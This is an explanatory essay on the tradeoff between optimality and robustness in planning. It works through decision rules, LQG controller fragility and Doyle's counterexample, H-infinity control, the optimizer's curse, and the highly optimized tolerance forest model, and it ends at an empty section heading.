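# The tradeoff between optimality and robustness in control and decision design

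## What does it mean for a plan to be optimal, robust or merely adequate?

Anyone who designs a machine, schedule, policy or campaign has to assume something about the conditions it will meet. An optimal plan gets the most out of those assumptions but often does badly when they are wrong, while a robust plan tolerates wrong assumptions but usually performs somewhat worse when they are right. An airline that leaves no slack between flights carries the most passengers on a clear day. When fog closes an airport for two hours, the airline's delays spread through the rest of its schedule, and a rival that left gaps between flights does better.

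Researchers in several fields have asked how much performance a planner should give up to protect against surprises, and they have developed terms for discussing the question. Two imaginary plans are enough to introduce these terms.

### Two plans and three states of the world

A planner must choose between a tuned plan and a robust plan. Conditions may match the planner's assumptions or depart from them mildly or severely. Each plan has a score in each case, and the planner counts 60 or more as success.

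| | As assumed | Mild surprise | Severe surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned plan | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Robust plan | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The "As assumed" column represents the *nominal model*, the description of the world that a planner assumes when designing a plan. The tuned plan is the *optimal plan* because it scores best if the nominal model is exactly right. The other columns show cases of *model error*, a gap between the nominal model and the world, where the tuned plan's score drops from 100 to 20 or 0. Planners call a plan *brittle* when its performance collapses like this after a small departure from the nominal model.

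The robust plan loses 5 points under a mild surprise and 15 under a severe one. A *robust plan* still performs acceptably when the world differs from the nominal model within stated bounds. Those bounds, here the two surprise columns, make up its *uncertainty set*. The plan has no guarantee outside that set and might also score 0 under an event its designer never listed, so calling a plan robust means little without saying what it is robust against. If conditions turn out as assumed, the robust plan scores 85 and the optimal plan scores 100. The 15-point difference is the *price of robustness*.

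An optimal plan can also be robust. For one class of automatic controllers, *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) proves that a controller optimal for an approximate model keeps the real system stable if the model is accurate enough. That controller may still perform worse than the one that is optimal for the real system.

Planners tend to overestimate how far they can trust a nominal model. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) criticizes policy analysts for routinely publishing exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data, which he calls "incredible certitude". The remedy in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) is to judge a plan by its results in every state that the planner thinks possible, including states that the model leaves out, which in the table means reading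 the whole row.

### Average score, worst score, chance of success

With the probabilities in the table, the tuned plan averages 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 0 = 91.6 points, and the robust plan averages 76.5 + 6.4 + 1.4 = 84.3. The tuned plan has the higher average, but its worst score is 0, compared with 70 for the robust plan, and it succeeds 90% of the time, while the robust plan always succeeds.

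Whether the tuned plan has the higher average depends on the planner's confidence in the nominal model. Let p be the probability that conditions turn out as assumed, and keep mild surprises four times as likely as severe ones. Given a surprise, the tuned plan averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16, and the robust plan 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78. Over all three states, the tuned plan averages 100p + 16(1 − p) and the robust plan 85p + 78(1 − p). The tuned plan is ahead when 15p > 62(1 − p), or p > 62/77 ≈ 0.805. The threshold is this high because the tuned plan scores 15 points more than the robust plan if the assumptions hold, but an average of 62 points less if they fail.

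Suppose one adviser puts p at 0.90 and another at 0.70. At 0.70 the robust plan leads by 82.9 to 74.8, so the advisers favor different plans because they disagree about the odds. When the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model, they face *deep uncertainty* and cannot use an average to settle the choice.

Averages also depend on what each point is worth. A candidate for office, for example, gains little from winning by thirty points instead of ten. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) reports John von Neumann's remark that when a venture can only succeed or fail, a planner loses nothing by scoring failure as 0 and success as 1. Scored that way, the tuned plan averages 0.90 and the robust plan 1.00, and the robust plan stays ahead for every value of p below 1. The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on whether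 points above 60 are worth having.

An *adequate plan* clears a set threshold of success, whether or not a better one exists. Both plans are adequate if the nominal model is right, but only the robust plan is adequate in all three states. An adequate plan may not be robust. One that scored 65, 30 and 10 would be adequate under the nominal model but fail after any surprise. Adequacy also depends on a party's *margin*, the resources or capability it has beyond what its plan needs if the nominal model is right. If a party had enough resources to add 40 points to every score in the table, its tuned plan would reach 60 after a mild surprise, and its chance of success would rise from 90% to 98%. With 60 extra points, either plan would succeed in all three states, so the choice between them would no longer affect success.

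### Rules for choosing without probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions in which the planner can list the possible states but has no probabilities for them. Under his *maximin* rule, the planner picks the plan whose worst score is highest. The worst scores here are 0 and 70, so the planner takes the robust plan. Wald wrote in terms of losses, so the rule becomes "minimax" (make the greatest loss as small as possible). In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), he proved that such solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Savage reports that Wald's only argument for adopting the rule was that it might appeal to some.

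*The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* pictures maximin as a game in which Nature moves second and picks the worst state for the planner. The second player can also be a real opponent. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses than the safest strategy when each faces an opponent who knows it and answers it perfectly. If an opponent could choose the column, the tuned plan would earn 0 and the robust plan 70, so the tuned plan's exploitability is 70.

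*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two planning methods on three test models with uncertain dynamics. The method that optimised for a single reference model fell short of the best achievable worst-case reward in all three, by 2, 0.925 and 0.3. More computation would not have closed these gaps, because the method was optimising reward under the reference model, not worst-case reward.

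Savage thought that Wald's rule could also be absurd, and illustrated this with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it loses 10 units if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. The worst outcome is −1 for replacing it and −10 for using it, so a maximin planner buys a new ladder. Suppose the planner can also test the old ladder for free. If the test sometimes passes a defective ladder, using the ladder after it passes has a worst-case expectation below −1, so the maximin planner still replaces it, whatever the test results.

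Savage's own version of the rule, *minimax regret*, avoids this. *Regret*, which Savage preferred to call "loss", is the difference between what a plan achieved and what the best plan for the actual circumstances would have achieved. The planner works out each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which it is smallest. In the table, the tuned plan's regrets are 0, 60 and 70 and the robust plan's are 15, 0 and 0. The largest regrets are therefore 70 and 15, so the planner picks the robust plan. In the ladder example, replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9. A planner who follows a free test that is wrong one time in ten has an expected regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. Both are below 2, the largest regret from always replacing the ladder, so the planner now follows the test. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter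 10* (2010) recommends the rule for elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards, and adds that policy analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, use it a lot.

Under minimax regret, adding a third plan can reverse the choice between the other two, a fault the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out. Suppose the table also includes a gamble that scores 170 if conditions are as assumed and −20 after either surprise. The best available score in the assumed state is now 170, so the tuned plan's regrets become 70, 60 and 70 and the robust plan's become 85, 0 and 0. The gamble's largest regret is 100. A planner who has to pick one plan outright switches from the robust plan to the tuned one, although the gamble is rejected and neither original plan has changed. Savage compared this to a shopper who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher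 also has geese. The objection is sound, and Savage accepted that the rule was "at best a rule of thumb". It is still useful, but a planner should be careful about which alternatives to include.

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people seldom have the information or computing power that any of these rules requires. Simon's planner sets a satisfactory level and takes the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 and accept the first offer above it, even though a later buyer might offer $25,000. Simon named this *satisficing* a year later. It can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. In two chess positions that Simon examined, looking eight moves ahead for each player would have meant considering about 10²⁴ possible lines of play, while searching for a good move instead of the best one meant considering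 fewer than 100. The satisfactory level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Satisficing does not by itself protect against surprise, since a plan may be satisfactory only under the nominal model. In practice, though, satisficing and robustness often go together. In what he presented only as an informal trial, Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to either very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability nobody could compute. They disliked the option and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. In a later passage quoted in Athenarium's *Rationality, search, and satisfaction*, Simon wrote that a decision maker can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general.

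### Withstanding surprise and responding to it

A robust plan withstands surprise without changing, while an adaptive plan changes once the surprise arrives. A sea wall higher than any expected flood is robust, whereas a town that watches its river gauges and evacuates in time is adaptive. Adaptation depends on *feedback*, which means correcting a course of action by observing its results. Simon's house seller is a simple example, starting with a high price and adjusting it as offers come in.

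Feedback can do better than both plans in the table. Suppose the planner can learn which state has arisen before committing, but doing so takes 5 points off the score. The planner then uses the tuned plan if conditions are as assumed and the robust plan otherwise, and scores 95, 75 or 65. The average is 92.8, above the tuned plan's 91.6, and every score is above 60. The average stays above the tuned plan's as long as learning the state takes off less than 6.2 points. Savage's main defence of cautious rules relied on observation that lowers the score only slightly, because a plan that includes it can have a small greatest loss without giving up much.

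If the news comes only after the tuned plan has gone too far to stop, the scores are 100, 20 and 0 again. An adaptive plan needs working sensors and enough time and freedom to change course, and it may be brittle to the loss of any of them. Fallbacks have a similar weakness. If the tuned plan has a fallback that scores 65 whenever the main route fails, it succeeds in all three states. But if the main route and the fallback both rely on one radio link, and the severe surprise is the loss of that link, the score in that state is 0 again. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats a plan's main route and its fallbacks together.

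### From nature to adversaries

Four groups of researchers met this tradeoff largely separately. Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, found it when controllers that were optimal on paper failed on real machines. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to schedules and supplies, found that small data errors could ruin an optimal schedule. Physicists met it when they asked why systems that cope well with familiar hazards break down under unfamiliar ones, and policy analysts met it when they advised governments whose experts could not agree on the odds. The groups did share some tools. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) lists robust optimisation, econometrics and decision making under severe uncertainty among the fields that Wald's minimax influenced. Most of this work deals with surprises from nature. Unlike nature, an adversary studies the plan, and it also has a plan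 of its own that model error can ruin. This raises the question of whether attackers or defenders give up more performance for robustness. It is also unclear whether a very capable adversary, such as a hypothetical hostile AI, would choose an adequate robust plan over the best one, and how much of its advantage would remain if it did.

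## Why can a design that is optimal for one model fail when the model is slightly wrong?

In the 1970s, control engineers found that their optimal controllers relied so heavily on the model that a slight error in it could make the system unstable. Decision analysts later described a separate problem that arises before a design is used. A search for the best option tends to pick one that the planner has overrated.

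### Feedback, LQR and LQG

A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, repeatedly measures a system and corrects deviations from a target. Engineers call the controlled system the *plant*. Its *state* is the set of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines its future behavior. For an aircraft's pitch, these might be the angle of the nose and its rate of change. *Gain* is the factor by which part of the control loop multiplies a signal. If an actuator has a gain of 1.1 but the model assumes 1, it pushes 10% harder than the designer intended.

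Feedback can also destabilize a system. If a correction is too strong or comes too late, the system overshoots, the next correction overshoots further, and the oscillation grows. Engineers measure how far a loop is from instability with two margins. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees, so 60° is a sixth of a cycle.

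The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the optimal controller for a plant with linear equations and a cost that adds up squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. Its command is a fixed weighted sum of the state variables. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount how researchers at MIT found that this controller is also robust. In 1975 P. K. Wong proved that the loop stays stable if the gain falls by as much as half (6 decibels) or rises without limit. A year later Safonov and Michael Athans proved that it also tolerates 60° of phase error. The controller has these margins even though the cost contains no term for them.

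LQR needs exact measurements of the whole state, which few machines provide. The *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller works from partial, noisy measurements. It adds a *Kalman filter*, which runs the model alongside the plant, predicts each measurement and corrects its estimate of the state in proportion to the prediction error. The controller then applies the LQR rule to the estimate. If the model and the noise statistics are right, no other controller has a lower average cost.

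Early attempts to use LQG went badly. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader fighter recommended "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify the theoretical design.

### Doyle's counterexample

Unlike LQR, LQG has no guaranteed margins. Doyle (1978) showed this with a single example in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*.

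Doyle's plant has two state variables. Each grows by itself if nothing pushes back, and the second also drives the first. The controller pushes on the second variable, while the sensor reads only the first, with noise of strength 1. Random disturbances of strength σ hit both variables equally. The designer chooses q, the weight on deviations relative to control effort. The optimal design then comes down to two numbers:

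- f = 2 + √(4 + q), which sets how strongly the controller acts on the estimated state
- d = 2 + √(4 + σ), which sets how strongly the filter corrects its estimate after a measurement

Suppose the actuator's real gain is m, while the design assumes that m = 1. The plant receives m times the command, but the filter computes its estimate as if the plant had received the command itself. Doyle combined the plant and filter equations and obtained a fourth-degree polynomial. The system is stable only if all the coefficients are positive, and the last one is 1 + (1 − m)df. At m = 1 this equals 1 for any d and f, so the design looks safe. As m rises above 1, the coefficient shrinks, and it reaches zero at m = 1 + 1/(df).

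With q = σ = 1, f and d are both 4.24 and df is 17.9, so a gain 5.6% too high destabilises the system. With q = σ = 1000, f and d are both 33.7 and df is about 1,135, so a gain 0.09% too high destabilises it. The other stability conditions set a lower limit on m. An LQR controller that measures both state variables keeps the same plant stable for every m above 2/f.

| Settings | Stable gains with LQR | Stable gains with LQG |
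|---|---|---|
| q = σ = 1 | above 0.47 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
| q = σ = 1000 | above 0.06 | 0.973 to 1.0009 |

Raising q and σ widens the range of gains that LQR tolerates but narrows it for LQG. Doyle pointed out that designers of the time often did this, by putting a small penalty on control effort or assuming large disturbances, as a rule of thumb for improving sensitivity. Even when q and σ are low, f and d are at least 4, so the LQG system never tolerates a gain more than 1/16, or 6.25%, too high.

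LQR tolerates a wrong gain because it acts on the state itself, so the next reading shows the gain's effect. In LQG, the wrong gain also corrupts the estimate on which the controller acts, and large values of f and d amplify the error. The optimisation ignores this because it computes the cost only at m = 1. A design that fails at m = 1.001 therefore scores the same as one that still works at m = 2, if their costs at m = 1 are equal. Optimised antennas and linear programs can fail for the same reason when their data are slightly off.

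Doyle's example rules out a general guarantee of robustness, but it does not show that every LQG controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that any particular LQG problem tolerates some model error under *certainty equivalence*, which means treating an estimated model as if it were exact. The amount depends on the problem, so Doyle's practical advice to test the margins of each design still holds.

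Doyle noted that stable plants can have vanishing margins too, and Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) construct one in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*. The fragility can be worse in digital control, where the controller acts at intervals. With a step of 0.1 seconds, a version of Doyle's example in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) stays stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007, and its phase margin is 0.07°. Lee and colleagues also show that LQR loses its guarantee in discrete time, even when the controller sees the whole state.

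Lee and colleagues' main example shows that a fragile design can perform well when the model is exact. As the penalty on control effort and the sensor noise shrink together, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but its sensitivity to model error grows without limit. Cutting both a hundredfold makes the cost about a thousand times more sensitive. A better sensor can thus lead to a more brittle design, because the optimal controller becomes more aggressive. They call the example contrived, but add that similar sensitivities occur in plants that respond strongly to some combinations of inputs and weakly to others.

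### Designing for the worst case

At the end of the 1978 paper, Doyle suggested making the loop more robust by designing the filter for noise that does not exist, so that it is less accurate and no longer optimal for the noise that actually occurs. Engineers developed this into *loop transfer recovery*. The designer assumes large fictitious random disturbances at the point where the controller acts on the plant. The filter then relies less on the model's predictions and more on the measurements, and the loop behaves more like an LQR loop. In Doyle's plant with q = 1, replacing the original disturbance with a fictitious one of strength 1,000,000 widens the range of stable gains from 0.92–1.06 to about 0.52–6.

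*H-infinity* control, which George Zames introduced in 1981, makes robustness part of the objective. LQG minimises the average response to noise with assumed statistics, whereas an H-infinity controller minimises the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. This applies Wald's minimax rule to feedback, since the design assumes the most damaging disturbance. Safonov and Fan trace one version of the method to work on game theory from 1967 and 1977.

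Limiting the worst amplification also protects against model error, by the *small-gain theorem*. Suppose the plant's response differs from the model's by at most 5% at any frequency. The error adds a signal to the loop that is at most 5% as large as the signal that caused it. If the loop amplifies signals at most tenfold, the added signal comes back at no more than 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 times its original size. After the next trip around the loop, at most a quarter is left, and the signal dies out. If the loop could amplify it 25 times, the signal might return 1.25 times as large and keep growing. A loop with peak amplification M therefore tolerates any error smaller than 1/M. Conversely, according to *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (2020), a controller that stabilises every plant within an error ε of the model must keep the relevant peak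 at or below 1/ε.

The theorem explains the figures in Doyle's example. With q = σ = 1, the peak amplification of the LQG loop is df = 17.9. Its reciprocal, 5.6%, is the excess gain that destabilised the loop. The LQR loop has a peak of 1.89, so it tolerates errors of up to 53%. The theorem's limit can be stricter than necessary when an engineer knows what kind of error to expect. If the gain can only be too low, the LQG loop stays stable for shortfalls of up to 7.9%.

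The same tradeoff appears in LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory. Each of its detectors has more than 300 feedback controllers, which keep the instrument in position but also add noise. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed LQG controllers for one part of the mirror alignment system. All had phase margins below 10°, while engineers usually require at least 30°. MacMillan and McCuller then looked for the least noisy controller whose peak amplification stayed under a set limit. A limit of about 1.27 guarantees a phase margin of 45°, and their method reached margins of about 45°.

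Noise rose as the margin grew, but the robust designs still did better than the controller that LIGO's engineers had tuned by hand. At the same phase margin, they could cut the loss of detection range about tenfold. This comparison is based on calculations, not measurements on the instrument. MacMillan and McCuller also warn that minimising the peak alone does not ensure low average noise, so they combined the two objectives. An H-infinity guarantee covers only the disturbances and errors that the designer included. Some limits, such as Bode's integral, apply to every controller, even with a perfect model.

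### The optimizer's curse

A design can also perform worse than predicted when the plant has not changed. Suppose a planner compares three designs, each with a true value of 0. The planner's estimates are right on average but have random, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the design with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the planner overestimates the chosen design's value by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

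James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Their figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, show that the bias grows with the number of options. The value for 30 options comes from a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

| Equally good options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
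|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The overestimate keeps growing as the number of options increases, but more and more slowly. For 1,000 options it is about 3.2 standard deviations. When a computer searches millions of designs with a noisy simulator, luck will therefore account for a good deal of the winning design's score.

The proof does not need the options to be equally good. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

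The bias is smaller when the options differ more in true value, because estimation errors then change the choice less often. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that if three options lie one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54. At a separation of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Their original article had put the overestimates at only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If the same mistaken oil price raises the forecast for every drilling plan equally, it does not favor any of them.

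A choice based on an inflated forecast can still be a good one, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally reliable and the planner knows nothing else about the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the planner should expect less from it than the estimate suggests. The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others, because the noisiest are the most likely to come out highest by chance.

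To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward the value the planner expected beforehand, with noisier estimates shrunk more. Suppose the true values of similar plans average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Plan A has an estimate of 58 with a standard error of 2, and plan B has an estimate of 64 with a standard error of 10. If values and errors follow bell curves, the planner keeps a fraction 5²/(5² + standard error²) of each estimate's distance from 50. That fraction is 0.86 for A and 0.2 for B, so the adjusted values are 56.9 and 52.8, which puts A ahead of B.

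If the assumed spread of true values is right, shrinking the estimates removes the bias in the forecast and improves the choice when the estimates differ in reliability. It cannot make a noisy estimate precise. When the estimates are equally reliable and every option has the same prior average, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged, so it helps a planner set a budget but not pick a plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the best correction depends on whether the planner wants an accurate forecast of the winner's value or the smallest regret from choosing wrongly. Shrinking also needs a prior distribution, and Ben-Haim asks where a planner can get one. Past projects of the same kind may supply it, but a planner facing deep uncertainty has no such record.

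More data will not necessarily help if the model is biased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. They fitted a predictive model to the simulated records, chose the policy it predicted would do best, and used the same model to estimate the gain. The estimate was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods.

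A common safeguard is to choose the policy with one half of the data and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other half. This removes the effect of random noise, but two models of the same type can share systematic errors, and the search favors decisions that those errors make look better than they are. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 used a fitted model to evaluate them. The simulation does not prove that the real gains were zero. After seeing the critique, one of the refugee-matching teams showed gains with a method that does not depend on a fitted model.

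The curse can also exaggerate how much performance a robust plan gives up. In the earlier table, the tuned plan scored 100 under the nominal model and the robust plan scored 85, an apparent loss of 15 points. Suppose the tuned plan had the highest score among ten equally good candidates, each scored with a standard error of 10 points, while the robust plan was not selected this way. The tuned plan's score is then about 15 points too high on average, so its true score is about 85, the same as the robust plan's. Before choosing the tuned plan for its extra points, a planner should score it again with a fresh test that does not rely on the same model.

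## How does optimising against known hazards create weakness to unknown ones?

Doyle's LQG controllers fail under a small gain error because the optimisation does not account for such errors. A more careful planner lists the hazards, estimates how likely each one is and protects the plan against them. Protection uses up money, space or speed, so a planner who wants the best average result puts most of the protection where trouble is likely. The plan then works very well against the listed hazards, but a cruder plan may do better if the list or the estimates are wrong.

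Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson described this effect in 1999 and 2000 and named it *highly optimized tolerance* (HOT). They meant it to cover living things as well as machines, because natural selection can also tune a system to its usual surroundings. Their main example is a model forest.

### A forest with firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a 32-by-32 grid in which each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid, and the planner knows how likely it is to land on each cell. If it hits a tree, fire spreads from neighbor to neighbor until the whole connected patch has burned; otherwise nothing burns. The planner wants the highest *yield*, the average share of cells that still hold a tree afterwards. Empty cells can serve as firebreaks, but each one takes up space that could hold a tree.

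In a forest that grows at random, sparse trees stand in small separate patches, so fires stay small. When trees cover about 59% of the cells, a connected patch begins to stretch across the whole grid. Beyond this *critical density*, one spark can burn most of the forest, and extra trees lower the yield. A random forest therefore never yields much more than 0.6.

Carlson and Doyle then designed a forest by starting with an empty grid and planting one tree at a time, always in the cell that raised the expected yield most. Sparks were most likely in the upper left corner. The procedure left lines of empty cells that divided the forest into compact patches, small in that corner and large elsewhere. It examined only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts but reached yields above 0.9, and the best yield approaches 1 as the grid grows.

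### How large each patch should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive the best patch sizes algebraically. They treat the forest as a continuous region of area 1, where p(r) is the density of sparks at position r and s(r) is the area of the patch containing r. A larger patch loses more trees when it burns but needs less firebreak per unit area.

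In two dimensions, a patch of area s needs a firebreak whose length grows with √s. Its cost is 2ag√s, where a is the cost per unit of length and g depends on the patch's shape (g = 1 for squares that share their edges). Dividing by s gives a firebreak cost of 2ag/√s per unit of area. The expected loss from fire per unit of area is p × s. At every position, the planner therefore wants to minimise

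p(r)s(r) + 2ag/√s(r)

The derivative with respect to s is zero when p = ag/s^(3/2), so the best patch size is

s(r) = [ag/p(r)]^(2/3)

In d dimensions the exponent is d/(d + 1). Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the best patch is a hundred times larger.

In a hypothetical forest, a spark is 125 times as likely to land in the western half as in the eastern half, and ag is 0.0007. The formula gives 100 western patches, each covering 0.5% of the forest, and 4 eastern patches of 12.5% each. About 99.2% of fires start in the west and burn 0.5% of the forest, while the other 0.8% start in the east and burn 12.5%. A planner with no idea where sparks will land would instead cut the forest into about 127 equal patches.

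| Average yield | Sparks as forecast | Sparks equally likely everywhere | East and west swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned patches | 98.2% | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| Equal patches | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The tuned layout gains 0.6 points if the forecast is right. It loses 5.3 points if sparks land evenly and 11.2 if the danger moves east, because the western firebreaks don't protect the eastern trees.

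The formula also determines how often fires of each size occur. If the spark density is a bell curve around one point, the ring of land where the density lies between p and p − dp has an area proportional to dp/p. The chance that the spark lands there is the area times p, so it is proportional to dp. Since p = ag/s^(3/2), a small change ds in patch size corresponds to a dp proportional to s^(−5/2)ds. The probability of a fire of size s therefore follows a *power law*, falling as s^(−5/2), or as s^−(2 + 1/d) in d dimensions.

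The chance of a fire of size s or more falls as s^(−3/2), so fires at least ten times as large are only about 32 times rarer. If fire sizes followed a bell curve, a fire ten times the usual size would practically never happen. Newman and colleagues confirmed the exponent in simulations on a 128 × 128 grid. Other spark distributions with thin tails give nearly the same law, but the exponent changes when the spark distribution itself follows a power law.

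### What undoes the design

If a tree grows in just one cell of a firebreak, fire can cross there and burn the patches on both sides. A change in where sparks land does more damage. When Carlson and Doyle let sparks land evenly across a forest tuned to a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, fire frequency increased in proportion to fire size, so the largest fires became the most common.

Neither surprise makes much difference to a random forest, because it has no barriers to breach and its average loss is the same wherever sparks tend to land. It is still not preferable, since it yields far less and its fires are larger on average. Researchers call the tuned forest *robust yet fragile*, meaning that it resists the disturbances its designer planned for but is very sensitive to others. Carlson and Doyle add that the planner can design for gaps or several sparks by giving up some yield. A common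 method is to stop planting before the yield peaks and leave more cells empty.

The random forest also illustrates a rival theory, *self-organized criticality*, which Per Bak and two other physicists proposed in 1987. It holds that many systems drift to a critical point by themselves. In its forest version, trees sprout at random, fires clear them, and the density settles near the critical value, where fire sizes follow a power law without any design. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) contrast the two theories in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*. The critical forest looks much the same everywhere and has a low yield, but it does not become more vulnerable when lightning starts striking in different places. The HOT forest is uneven and has a high yield, but it is extremely fragile to such a change. Since both theories predict power laws, you cannot tell from a power law in accident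 records which one applies. Carlson and Doyle suggest testing a system by making small rearrangements to it. If its behavior changes radically, it is probably HOT.

### Giving up a little yield to avoid ruin

Newman and colleagues object to maximising yield even when the firebreaks are perfect and the forecast is right, because the power law makes disastrous fires too frequent. They compare the planner to a gambler who maximises total return and is certain to go broke eventually, when more cautious betting could avoid ruin.

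Their alternative is *constrained optimization with limited deviations*, or COLD. The planner maximises the average of (1 − s)^α/α, where s is the share of the forest that burns. At α = 1 every lost tree counts the same, which reproduces the HOT design. Lower values of α give large fires more weight. At α = −3, a fire that burns half the forest counts about 19 times as much as one that burns a tenth, and losing the whole forest counts as infinitely bad.

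On a 128 × 128 grid, the mean yield was 0.904 for the HOT design, 0.900 at α = −3 and 0.888 at α = −5. By giving up 0.4 or 1.6 percentage points of yield, the planner eliminated fires that burned the whole forest and made other large fires much rarer. Newman and colleagues note that the loss of yield could be larger in other models, for example if firebreaks were expensive.

They only conjecture that a COLD forest also stands up better to gaps in firebreaks and changes in the spark distribution. They reason that its largest patches are smaller, so less burns when two of them merge or when sparks land in unexpected places. The two-halves example supports this. Cutting each of the four eastern patches in two lowers the yield under the forecast only from 98.22% to 98.18%. If sparks land evenly, however, the yield rises from 92.3% to 95.4%, and if east and west swap, it rises from 86.4% to 92.5%.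 A gap between two eastern patches now exposes 12.5% of the forest to one fire instead of 25%. The loss under the forecast is small because yield changes very little near its maximum, so the planner can move some way from the optimum before losing much. Still, the example has only two regions and doesn't test hazards other than fire.

### How well the model fits real systems

The model's fire sizes do not match those of real forests. Newman and colleagues point out that the chance of a fire of size s or more falls roughly as s^(−1/2) in real forests, but as s^(−3/2) in the model. Fires at least ten times as large are about 3 times rarer in real forests and about 32 times rarer in the model.

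Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, attribute the mismatch to the algebra above, which assumes enough firebreaks for patch size to vary smoothly across the forest. If the planner can build only a few, the exponent falls from 1 + 1/d to 1/d, which is 1/2 in two dimensions. That value agrees well with wildfire data, and the sparse version also fits web file sizes and power outages. In a one-dimensional model with a limited number of cuts, small fires follow the steeper law and large fires the flatter one. The explanation is plausible, but matching the data is weaker evidence for a theory that allows either exponent.

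Real fires may not follow a power law. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) found that historical fire catalogs and a detailed fire simulation both agreed with HOT. However, *Spatiotemporal prediction of wildfire size extremes with Bayesian finite sample maxima* compared five distributions on held-out fire records, and a lognormal, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, performed best. A distribution with a power-law tail predicted fires far larger than any in the data.

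This matters less for the argument about fragility than it may seem. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential feature of HOT and say the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". A tuned layout is vulnerable to a changed forecast whatever the exact distribution of fire sizes, as the example with two halves shows. However, the forest model cannot be used to determine how fragile a particular power grid or organism is.

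The planner in the model is also indifferent to risk. Newman and colleagues show that the power law depends on this, and they expect risk-averse people to prefer COLD designs. Evolution might maximise yield, although COLD designs could do better over long periods because they survive rare events.

### Many planners instead of one

Few large systems have a single designer. Vorobeychik and colleagues divided a 128 × 128 forest equally among 1 to 16,384 landowners, each of whom maximised the yield of their own plot. With one owner, the model reproduces the HOT design.

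When planting was free, dividing the forest among up to a few hundred owners reduced the total yield only slightly. Each owner built firebreaks against fires from neighboring plots, even where lightning was rare, and some neighbors built them jointly. A single planner would have considered many of these firebreaks wasteful, but they made the forest less dependent on the lightning forecast. Vorobeychik and colleagues found that, with some intermediate numbers of owners, the forest withstood the expected lightning and was not very fragile to a change in where it struck.

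With 4,096 owners and free planting, the yield was close to zero because each owner held only four cells and ignored the danger that their trees posed to everyone else. Divided control therefore protected the forest against a wrong forecast only while each plot was large enough for its owner to gain from a firebreak.

### Evolution and short memories

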